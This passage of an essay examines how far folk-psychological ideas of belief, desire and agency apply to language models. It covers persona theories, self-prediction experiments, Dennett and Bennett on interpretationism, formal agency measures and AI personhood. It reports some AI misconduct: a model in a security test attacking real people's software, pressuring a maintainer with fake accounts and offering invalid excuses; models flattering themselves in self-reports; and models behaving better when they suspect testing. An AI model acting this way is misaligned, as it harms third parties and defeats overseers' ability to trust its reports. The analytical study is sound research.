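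Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. On one view, the underlying model is like simulation software, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. On the opposite view, the model has alien goals and only plays the assistant, so it could stop doing so. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple mechanism chooses among characters. For example, if developers trained a model to keep users talking, it might learn to switch to whichever character a particular user found hardest to leave, even though none of the characters was trying to keep the user talking. In the last two cases, someone who understood the assistant's character perfectly could still fail to predict what it did.

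The existing evidence doesn't settle which view is right. In one experiment, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message saying that a coin toss would decide the assistant's task, with heads for a probability puzzle and tails for a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message broke off just before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many such messages, the model from before the second stage of training typically gave the two results about equal probability. The assistant's preferences apparently influenced what the model wrote in the user's part of the conversation.

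Marks and colleagues expect that much longer training in the second stage could give a model goals that don't belong to any character. They hadn't noticed their approach becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew a great deal, but they think it could become much less useful in future.

### Judging ability by human standards

If a colleague can do calculus, we can safely assume that she can add. In 2024, two groups of researchers tested what happens when people reason about language models this way.

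Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected nearly 19,000 judgements about 79 kinds of task. People saw whether a respondent had answered one question correctly and judged whether the same respondent would get another question right. Their judgements were regular enough for a computer program to predict, but the language models' successes and failures followed a different pattern. When mistakes mattered a lot, a more capable model could do worse than a less capable one on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes led people to trust it with questions it couldn't answer.

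Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that people judge an AI system's ability by how hard its tasks would be for a human. People took success at a task humans find hard as strong evidence that the system was good in general, and failure at a task humans find easy as strong evidence that it wasn't. In a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice, equally unhelpful answers reduced people's trust more when they were less like the answers people had expected.

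Those models were far weaker than today's, which may no longer make the errors that misled people. The studies' findings about people, who had only other humans to generalise from, are more likely to last.

More recent results suggest that other models are a better basis for comparison. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested nine models, three of them in two versions, on exam questions in different subjects. The average performance of the other models predicted which subjects would be hard for a given model, with a correlation of 0.83. Only about 4% of the reliably measured variation was peculiar to the individual model. Users can therefore learn a lot about how well a model will do in a subject from how well other models have done in it. The study didn't ask people to make predictions, so its results don't show whether users have stopped judging models by human standards.

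### Asking a model about itself

Blandfort and Pawar mainly studied whether models can predict their own behaviour. They used nine sets of tests, including ones for lying under pressure, misusing tools, breaking rules and dropping a correct answer when a user disagrees. They measured how often each model did these things in various situations, and asked it to predict the results. To find out whether the model's predictions drew on knowledge of itself, they also asked it the same questions about capable AI agents in general. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and the model's own behaviour.

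| What the model had to go on | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

With only a description, the models' predictions about themselves were practically worthless. Seeing the test questions helped, but it helped about as much when the models were asked about AI agents in general, as the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance. A model's behaviour correlated more strongly with other models' predictions about themselves (0.35) than with its own predictions about itself. Models also had no advantage in using their own records. When Blandfort and Pawar showed a model how it had behaved in other situations, its predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with its behaviour, compared with 0.28 for a different model that read the same record.

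The best predictor, at 0.53, was simply how the other models had behaved on average, which doesn't involve asking the model anything.

The one clear effect of asking about "you" was that the answers became more flattering. The models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general when they had only a description, and about 9 points below when they could see the test questions. They also predicted higher scores for themselves on the exam questions.

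The larger models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably more accurate about themselves than the smaller ones, although the results don't rule out a small improvement. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned from text how AI assistants tend to behave, and that nothing in their training rewards them for recognizing how they differ from other assistants.

These results are consistent with Smolin and Wilder's, because the questions were different. A model's estimate that a patient is probably ill is about the patient, and the model can use the same evidence again when it decides whether to screen him. Its statement that it would never give in to a user is about its own behavior across many conversations, and the model may have no record of any of them.

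People can't reliably predict their own behaviour either. Hardly anyone who hears about Milgram's experiment expects that they would have obeyed. But McGeer thinks that when the neighbour says she will mow on Saturday, she is partly making up her mind, and she can then try to do what she said. The models made their predictions separately from the tests that measured their behaviour, so they had no comparable chance to try to do what they had predicted. This experiment didn't test whether a model keeps to a commitment that it can still read in the same conversation.

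Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before it. When people describe themselves, by contrast, their behaviour can move closer to the description.

### An attack on a real person

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found a more serious mismatch between words and actions in July 2026. It was testing whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a piece of data. The model also had access to the real internet, which was AISI's normal practice at the time, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting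 incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, which caused no harm, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code.

To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in simulation and ran variations of it (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They also asked the model directly what it would be permissible to do there. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when they asked it, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers also told the model that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test, but this did not lower the rate of attacks (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s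 incident*, 2026).

Folk psychology predicts that people will change what they are doing when they learn that their reason for doing it no longer holds. If a woman is putting off mowing to avoid disturbing the baby next door, her neighbour can get her to start by telling her that the baby has gone out. Folk psychology would predict a similar change in a language model, but when researchers replayed a scenario and changed the fact that should have mattered most, the model behaved as before.

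The attacks are still hard to explain by beliefs and desires, even though Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If it believed that, it was no more a murderer than an actor who fires what he takes to be a stage gun. In the replays, unlike the original incident, the people were simulated, so a model that disbelieved the researchers would have been right. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model's justifications for thinking so were invalid. It is also hard to see why a model sincerely convinced that nobody was real would so often say the opposite when they asked.

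Perhaps the model believed that the attack would do harm but cared more about finishing the task. It had said that an attack would be harmful, which isn't the same as saying that it wouldn't attack. An observer who didn't assume that the model cared about strangers could have predicted that telling it about a real person would make no difference. Indifference to strangers fits the attack rates well but doesn't explain the excuses, since a model that didn't care about the harm would have no need to argue that there wasn't any. To a human observer, the model looks like someone who has already decided what to do and is looking for a way to justify it. The replays don't show whether anything similar was happening in the model.

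The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case. UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate is only partly reassuring, since a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one.

### Which expectations carry over

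A hospital that used a capable model to choose patients for kidney screening could rely on some of the expectations it has of people. If the model put a patient's risk at 30% and the rule was to screen anyone above 20%, staff could expect it to recommend screening however they worded the rule. If they learned that its developers had accidentally trained it to falsify one kind of record, they would be wise to check the other kinds too, as they would with a dishonest clerk.

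People shouldn't assume that a language model that diagnoses better than most doctors can also do everything doctors find easy. The model's statement that it would never alter a record to meet a target would also tell them very little about whether it would. They would learn more by testing it under that sort of pressure and counting how often it alters a record, or by finding out how similar models have behaved.

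The expectation that stated reasons guide action needs the most care, because people rely on it so much with each other. It often fails with people too, but a person who gives a reason will remember giving it, and so will the listener, who can complain if she ignores it. Her reputation also depends partly on whether she does what she says. A language model can produce the same words without that memory or accountability, and may sound just as sincere.

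A model's reasons may still guide what it does. An observer can check this as the man next door did, by changing the fact the reason mentions and seeing whether the behaviour changes. When Smolin and Wilder changed how bad they said a missed diagnosis would be, the strongest model changed its decisions roughly as it should have. But Mythos 5 attacked just as often when AISI's researchers told it that its target was a real person.

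## Does predictable behaviour make an AI system an agent?

A hospital that can predict a model's screening decisions may not care whether the model believes anything about its patients, but a court deciding whether an AI system lied needs to know what the system believed, because a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. According to *interpretationism*, having beliefs and desires is just behaving in ways that can be predicted well enough by attributing them. If this is true, researchers who can predict a system's behaviour well enough by attributing beliefs to it have also shown that it has beliefs.

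Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman give a precise version of this view in a 2025 paper that Smolin and Wilder quote. On their version, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. A system that passes this test is also an agent, since it acts on its beliefs and desires.

The definition ignores what is inside the system. Lederman and Mahowald point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that it lets very simple creatures have beliefs and doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. They think the definition could also solve a puzzle about language models. If a model were a kind of photocopier, its words would get all their meaning from human authors, but models sometimes seem to refer to things by names that no author has used. If a model has beliefs and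 intentions, it can give a name its meaning, as a person can.

### Patterns and noise

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs to patterns in data. This is his answer to the worry that good predictions can't show that beliefs are real, since a way of talking can be useful without being true.

Dennett prints a 900-dot picture of five black bars, then adds random errors. Someone could send this picture to a friend by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls such a list the *bit map*. A much shorter description would be "ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, except for dots 57 and 88". According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, even if nobody has thought of it. With enough errors, the list of exceptions becomes as long as the bit map, and no pattern is left.

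In the same way, "she wants to mow before her guests arrive" is a short description of a great many movements, with some exceptions.

Dennett's best example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It consists of a grid of cells, each either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid's future perfectly. Yet some groups of cells behave like moving objects, and mathematicians have proved that one could use them to build a working computer, which could play chess. William Poundstone calculated that a self-copying machine containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells.

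An observer who had worked out which groups of cells stood for which chess moves could predict what this enormous pattern would do next by looking for White's best move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The observer would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might break it. Nothing in this world is hidden and its physics is completely known, so the example shows that something can have a pattern of goals even when it also has a full mechanical explanation.

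Suppose that Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently, and that both do well when they bet on what she will do. They disagree in some cases, including serious ones, but they win these bets about equally often, and each treats the losses as noise. Dennett accepts the awkward consequence that there may then be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. Fodor would disagree, because he thinks beliefs are structures in the brain and that at most one interpretation can match them.

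### The trouble with thermostats

A thermostat closes a switch when the room is too cold. Someone could say it wants the room to be at 20°C, believes the room is colder than that, and believes closing the switch will help. These attributions accurately predict the thermostat's behaviour, so interpretationism seems to imply that it has beliefs.

Some interpretationists accept this, but others add a condition. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) describes a version on which good predictions are enough only if attributing beliefs to a system explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. This seems to exclude the thermostat, because we can explain what it does by saying that a metal strip bends as it cools and closes the switch, and attributing a belief adds nothing. But physiology could in principle explain every movement of a dog, often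 more precisely than the dog's desires can, so the interpretationist has to say how the desires explain the dog's behaviour better.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) answers with what he calls the *unity condition*. We may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when they connect episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Bennett imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. A single description of this mechanism covers everything the creature does to eat, so there is no reason to say that it wants food.

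A dog, by contrast, may chase a rabbit, dig up a bone, beg at the table or nose open a cupboard. A physiologist might explain each of these actions separately, but they have no single stimulus or kind of movement in common. In each case, though, the dog can get food and does something likely to get it. Someone who sees this can predict that the dog will go after the next rabbit by some means, which they could not predict from any list of reflexes.

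The dog will sometimes be wrong, such as when it digs where there is no bone. Bennett allows for this by comparing each situation with others that the dog would see as similar and that do contain food. The dog's behaviour still fits the pattern if it would probably have got the dog food in one of those situations.

He uses the same method to decide *what* an animal wants. A monkey that gives an alarm call may want its companions to believe there is a leopard nearby, or may just want them up a tree. If it calls only when climbing would help, the desire to get them up a tree is enough to explain its calls. If it also calls when they could use the information in other ways, such as by hiding, wanting any single response wouldn't explain all its calls, and we have some reason to think it wants them to believe there is a leopard nearby.

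Bennett's condition comes in degrees, and he says it doesn't distinguish animals from artefacts. The condition also makes interpretationism more plausible, because it explains why nearly everyone treats talk of a thermostat's beliefs as a joke.

### Three machines

An ordinary lawn mower fails the test. A mechanic can explain every start in one sentence about fuel, air, compression and a spark, though the owner may say that the mower doesn't want to start. When its usual way of cutting the grass fails, the mower never switches to another.

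A cheap robot mower is only a slightly better candidate for agency. Suppose it turns at random when it reaches a wire around the lawn, backs away when its bumper touches something, and follows the wire to its charger when the battery runs low. These three rules cover everything it does, so "it wants to avoid the flowers" is a handy way to say that the wire runs between the mower and the flowers.

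A more expensive mower might have a camera and a map. If a wheelbarrow blocks the gap beside the shed, the mower goes round the pond. If somebody carries the mower to the far corner of the garden, it finds a new way back to the uncut strip. These episodes have no single movement or signal in common, yet an observer can predict that the mower will reach the strip without knowing how it will get there. It may even try to cut artificial turf, a mistake we would expect from something that aims to cut grass. By Bennett's standard, there is a modest case for attributing a single goal to the mower, at least within a garden.

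Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a much better candidate, the *language agent*, which is a language model inside a program that gives it a memory and lets it plan. Joon Sung Park and colleagues put several of these into a simulated town called Smallville. The program stored each agent's observations and plans as sentences, picked out the relevant ones, and had the model write a plan for the day. One agent's initial description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

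Little connects all these conversations except the party. The program retrieved some sentences and the model continued them, but that describes everything else the agent did too, so it doesn't help anyone predict whom the agent would invite next. One successful party is still weak evidence, because Bennett's test also requires knowing what the agent would have done if, for example, the venue had closed or half the guests had refused.

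### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block thought that no amount of behaviour could show that a machine is intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It talks as sensibly as a person, but Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster.

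The unity condition doesn't obviously exclude this machine. The rule "Find the conversation so far and print the next line" covers everything the machine does, but we can't use it to predict what the machine will print unless we have the table. The table is a kind of bit map, and the shortest way to predict the machine would be to treat it as a person with opinions.

Interpretationists often reply that nobody could build Block's lookup table. If the person typing had only ten choices at each of a hundred turns, the table would have to cover 10¹⁰⁰ different conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. So any real system that converses well, including a language model, must be doing something cleverer than looking up whole conversations. Block could accept all this, because he was asking what intelligence is, and a machine that can't be built can still be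 a counterexample to a definition of it.

An interpretationist can also say that the machine does have beliefs, which few people find easy to accept, or that the pattern in its replies comes from its programmers' beliefs. The programmers had to think about every line, and their beliefs would explain the sensible replies and any mistakes in the table. The last answer seems the best, but it implies that behaviour alone doesn't determine whether something has beliefs, because it also matters who or what produced the behaviour.

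Realists would rather examine a system's internal workings from the start. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers whether a language model has internal representations of the world and whether it is disposed to act on them. Block's machine would lack such representations, whatever it said.

### Putting numbers on agency

AI researchers have tried to turn ideas like these into tests that anyone could apply. Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed one in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a *device* by a rule that takes it from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the goal it is trying to achieve. They then use Bayes' rule to compare the two kinds of description:

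P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) × P(agent) / P(behaviour)

P(behaviour | agent) is the probability that the agent descriptions give to what the system did, averaged over many possible goals. P(behaviour) is the same probability averaged over agents and devices together. Suppose the agent descriptions gave a robot mower's path a probability of 0.02 and the device descriptions gave it 0.005. An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely would end up 80% sure that the mower was an agent. One who began at 10% would end at about 31%. Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative for this sort of reason. A thermostat would be unlikely to count as an agent, because a very short rule already predicts its behaviour perfectly.

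*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, instead defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. An experimenter could test a thermostat by rewiring the house so that closing the switch made the room colder. The thermostat would go on closing the switch in the cold, whereas a person would soon stop. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently for such a house, so the thermostat and its designers together might meet the criterion. Similarly, a language model might not adapt during a conversation, but might have come out of training with a different policy if its actions had had different effects during training. The tester therefore has to decide whether training counts as part of the system.

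The criterion can also help identify which goal a system has. For instance, learning that its target was a real person did not change how often Claude Mythos 5 attacked, but the model might have behaved very differently if attacking could no longer get it the data.

Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024) measure how strongly a system pursues a particular goal. They ask how much better one can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues the goal than by guessing at random:

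goal-directedness = the average of log(probability of the choice given the goal ÷ probability of the choice at random)

As in inverse planning, the assumption allows for mistakes, and the researchers set β to whatever value fits best. Suppose a mower can go in four directions, only one of which leads to uncut grass, and it takes that one 80% of the time. The best-fitting model gives that direction a probability of 0.8 and the others about 0.067 each, while random guessing gives each of the four 0.25. Using base-2 logarithms, the score is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.25) + 0.2 × log(0.067/0.25), or about 0.96. A mower that always went the right way would score 2, and one that moved at random would score 0.

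This score doesn't show whether a simpler mechanical rule would have predicted the mower equally well. The cheap mower could score highly for the goal of reaching its charger, even though it only follows a wire. Orseau and colleagues' comparison would be more likely to detect the simpler rule.

### Is agency in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such test can measure an objective property. In their example, a mouse that heads for cheese in a maze may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all of these predict the same path. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Whoever applies the test has to choose which goals to consider, and anyone can invent a more detailed goal.

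The tests are harder to apply when other animals are present. If one of two mice moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious problem for testing AI systems, because most of them deal with people or with each other.

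Rajcic and Søgaard don't think that looking inside a system solves the problem. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers set during training. The program did no better than chance. But networks can do the same task with very different weights, so it is hard to identify a goal from the weights alone. The researchers who found a pattern connected with bad behaviour in GPT-4o looked at the model's activity instead.

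They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and they would rather watch AI systems act in realistic simulations. They are right that the score depends on the chosen goal and model. But once those are fixed, everyone who calculates it should get the same answer, and a bad choice will lead to bad predictions. Dennett makes a similar point about astrology, whose followers also see patterns everywhere. He says that people have got rich by selling those patterns but never by betting on them.

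### Predicting behaviour in unfamiliar situations

Researchers who work on *alignment* (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) worry most about untested situations. They disagree about how much the intentional stance can help there.

Some argue that the intentional stance, which treats a system as an agent with beliefs and desires, can't on its own support a forecast of what an AI system would do if it could cause a catastrophe. Even if the stance has predicted the system's behaviour well so far, none of the observed cases involved the system causing a catastrophe, so this record gives little reason to think that the same beliefs and desires would predict what it did if it could cause one. To make that forecast, researchers would need to know why the stance works on the system, for example from the system's mechanism, its training or trends across many systems.

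Others reply that a good interpretation should predict behaviour in new situations as well as old ones, and that we can make this part of the definition of an agent. They agree that we need further evidence to know whether an interpretation will do so. On their view, knowledge of the mechanism supplies that evidence, but the claim it supports is still about beliefs and goals.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about definitions, and both sides would give the same practical advice. A robot mower might want short grass, or it might want its camera to show short grass. The two desires predict the same behaviour in every garden where its makers have tested it, but different behaviour when mud covers the lens. As with Ella, we can't tell from a good record which interpretation to use. But unlike Brown and Jones, the makers can look at how the mower works before mud covers the lens.

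People can predict each other well in unfamiliar situations without examining the mechanism behind the behaviour, but they are mostly predicting minds much like their own. Nobody can assume that a language model works like a human mind, and Smolin and Wilder's successful predictions concerned only single decisions.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that AI safety depends on knowing a system's goals and how it represents the world, and that researchers should interpret both its mechanisms and its behaviour in these terms. However, *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that current tools for finding beliefs inside a model are too fragile to use without evidence from behaviour. If so, researchers need evidence from both a system's internals and its behaviour, and should be most cautious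 where the two conflict.

### Which thing is the agent?

Some users come to think that a new being has emerged from their weeks or months of conversation with a chatbot. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes a description of people who give this being a name, such as "Aura", and worry about its future. Congdon says this became much more common in early 2025, with a particularly sycophantic version of GPT-4o. It isn't obvious what Aura is, even if Aura has beliefs.

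If a user is talking to an agent, that agent could be the trained model, which is a huge set of numbers. But the same model may be producing arguments for a claim in one conversation and against it in another. The agent could also be the hardware that runs the model, but that hardware serves other users too. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He calls it a *quasi-agent* with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which lets him discuss its behaviour without deciding whether it has a mind.

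The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting companion a user seems to have when talking to an AI system is an illusion. A computer in Vancouver may produce one reply, another in Virginia the next and a third in Texas the one after that. Only the text of the conversation so far connects these replies, and Birch thinks this isn't enough for a single mind.

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply to Birch that the agent is the character, which exists in the conversation and not inside any computer. They compare the character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that one man after another takes over. They think the character has the right kind of continuity if what it learns early in a conversation affects what it does later, whichever computer produces the words.

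They use Dennett's account of patterns to argue that such a character has a mind, but don't try to prove that the account is right. They contrast the character with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway called Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two would have no reason to agree about what Wilson thought, because the ball never does anything that could show either of them to be wrong. Two users who predict that a chatbot will refuse a request can find out they were wrong, and both will revise their idea of it in the same way.

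Predictable behaviour doesn't by itself show that a character has a mind of its own. Keeling and Street describe two friends playing *Dungeons & Dragons*, Roberta as a ruthless queen and Callum as a bard. Callum can predict the queen by considering what she wants, but he can do at least as well by considering what Roberta wants and how she thinks the queen would behave. This also lets him predict what happens when Roberta steps out of the role. The two players' minds are enough to explain how the characters behave, so there is no need to suppose that the queen and the bard have minds too.

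Keeling and Street think a chatbot is different because nothing behind the character has a unified mind, so there is no Roberta. This is the weakest part of their argument. Marks and colleagues, whose persona selection model they draw on, leave open the possibility that the underlying model has goals of its own and only plays the assistant. If it did, the character would be in the queen's position. Keeling and Street also admit that some characters are too thin to count as agents. For example, when a user tells a model to be a pirate and it says "Arrr", the instruction is enough to explain the reply.

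An interpretationist can give different answers for different purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will be good at chemistry should think about the model, but someone who wants to know whether it will remember their dog's name should think about the conversation. This flexibility becomes a problem when we want to hold an AI system to a promise, because whatever made the promise must also be what keeps it.

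### From agent to person

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) proposes three conditions that an AI system would have to meet to be a person, based partly on Dennett's.

- **Agency.** It is useful to describe the system in terms of beliefs and goals, and the system adapts to achieve coherent goals in a wide range of environments.
- **Theory of mind.** The system has beliefs about what others believe, and can use them to communicate in language.
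- **Self-awareness.** The system knows facts about itself, knows that they apply to it, can learn about itself by introspection, and can evaluate its own goals and change them.

A system can have the first part of agency without the second, although Ward treats the two as essentially equivalent. For example, it is useful to say that a chess computer wants to win, even though the computer can't do anything except play chess. Predictable behaviour is evidence of the first part, but finding evidence of the second requires testing the system in many different settings and putting obstacles in its way.

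Self-awareness requires still more. Ward borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry, who saw a trail of sugar on a shop floor and eventually realised that he was making the mess. He had known that some shopper had a torn bag, but only the thought "it's me" gave him a reason to stop. Similarly, an AI system might know that systems of a certain kind should send their users regular updates, but send none because it doesn't know that it is one of those systems.

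Ward thought the evidence in early 2025 was mixed. Models that researchers had trained to take risks could describe themselves as risk-takers, even though their training included no such description. That suggests some capacity for introspection, but Blandfort and Pawar later found that models predict themselves no better than they predict AI agents in general, which suggests that the capacity is limited.

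Ward knew of no test for whether a system can evaluate its own goals and change them. Such a test would have to look for something like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants to be rid of his craving and acts on that desire. Suppose a system found from its own records that it flattered users, judged that this was bad, and left itself reminders to stop, without being told to improve. If it flattered users less a month later, that would be real evidence that it could evaluate and change its goals. A model can easily write that it would like to be more honest, whatever it goes on to do, so such a statement would not be real evidence.

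A system that could reconsider its own goals might be harder to predict, because an observer who knew its old goals would still have to work out which ones it would keep. Ward points out that such a system would be harder to align, and that if it were a person, it might be wrong to control it as people control other software.

Ward leaves open whether personhood requires anything else, such as a body or a lasting identity. A lasting identity seems especially important for being answerable for one's actions. Copies of a model can run side by side, and developers can retrain one of them slightly, so it isn't clear whether there would be one person or thousands. Leibo and colleagues would let a community settle this by deciding what to hold responsible, but whatever the community chose would still need to remember its own commitments.
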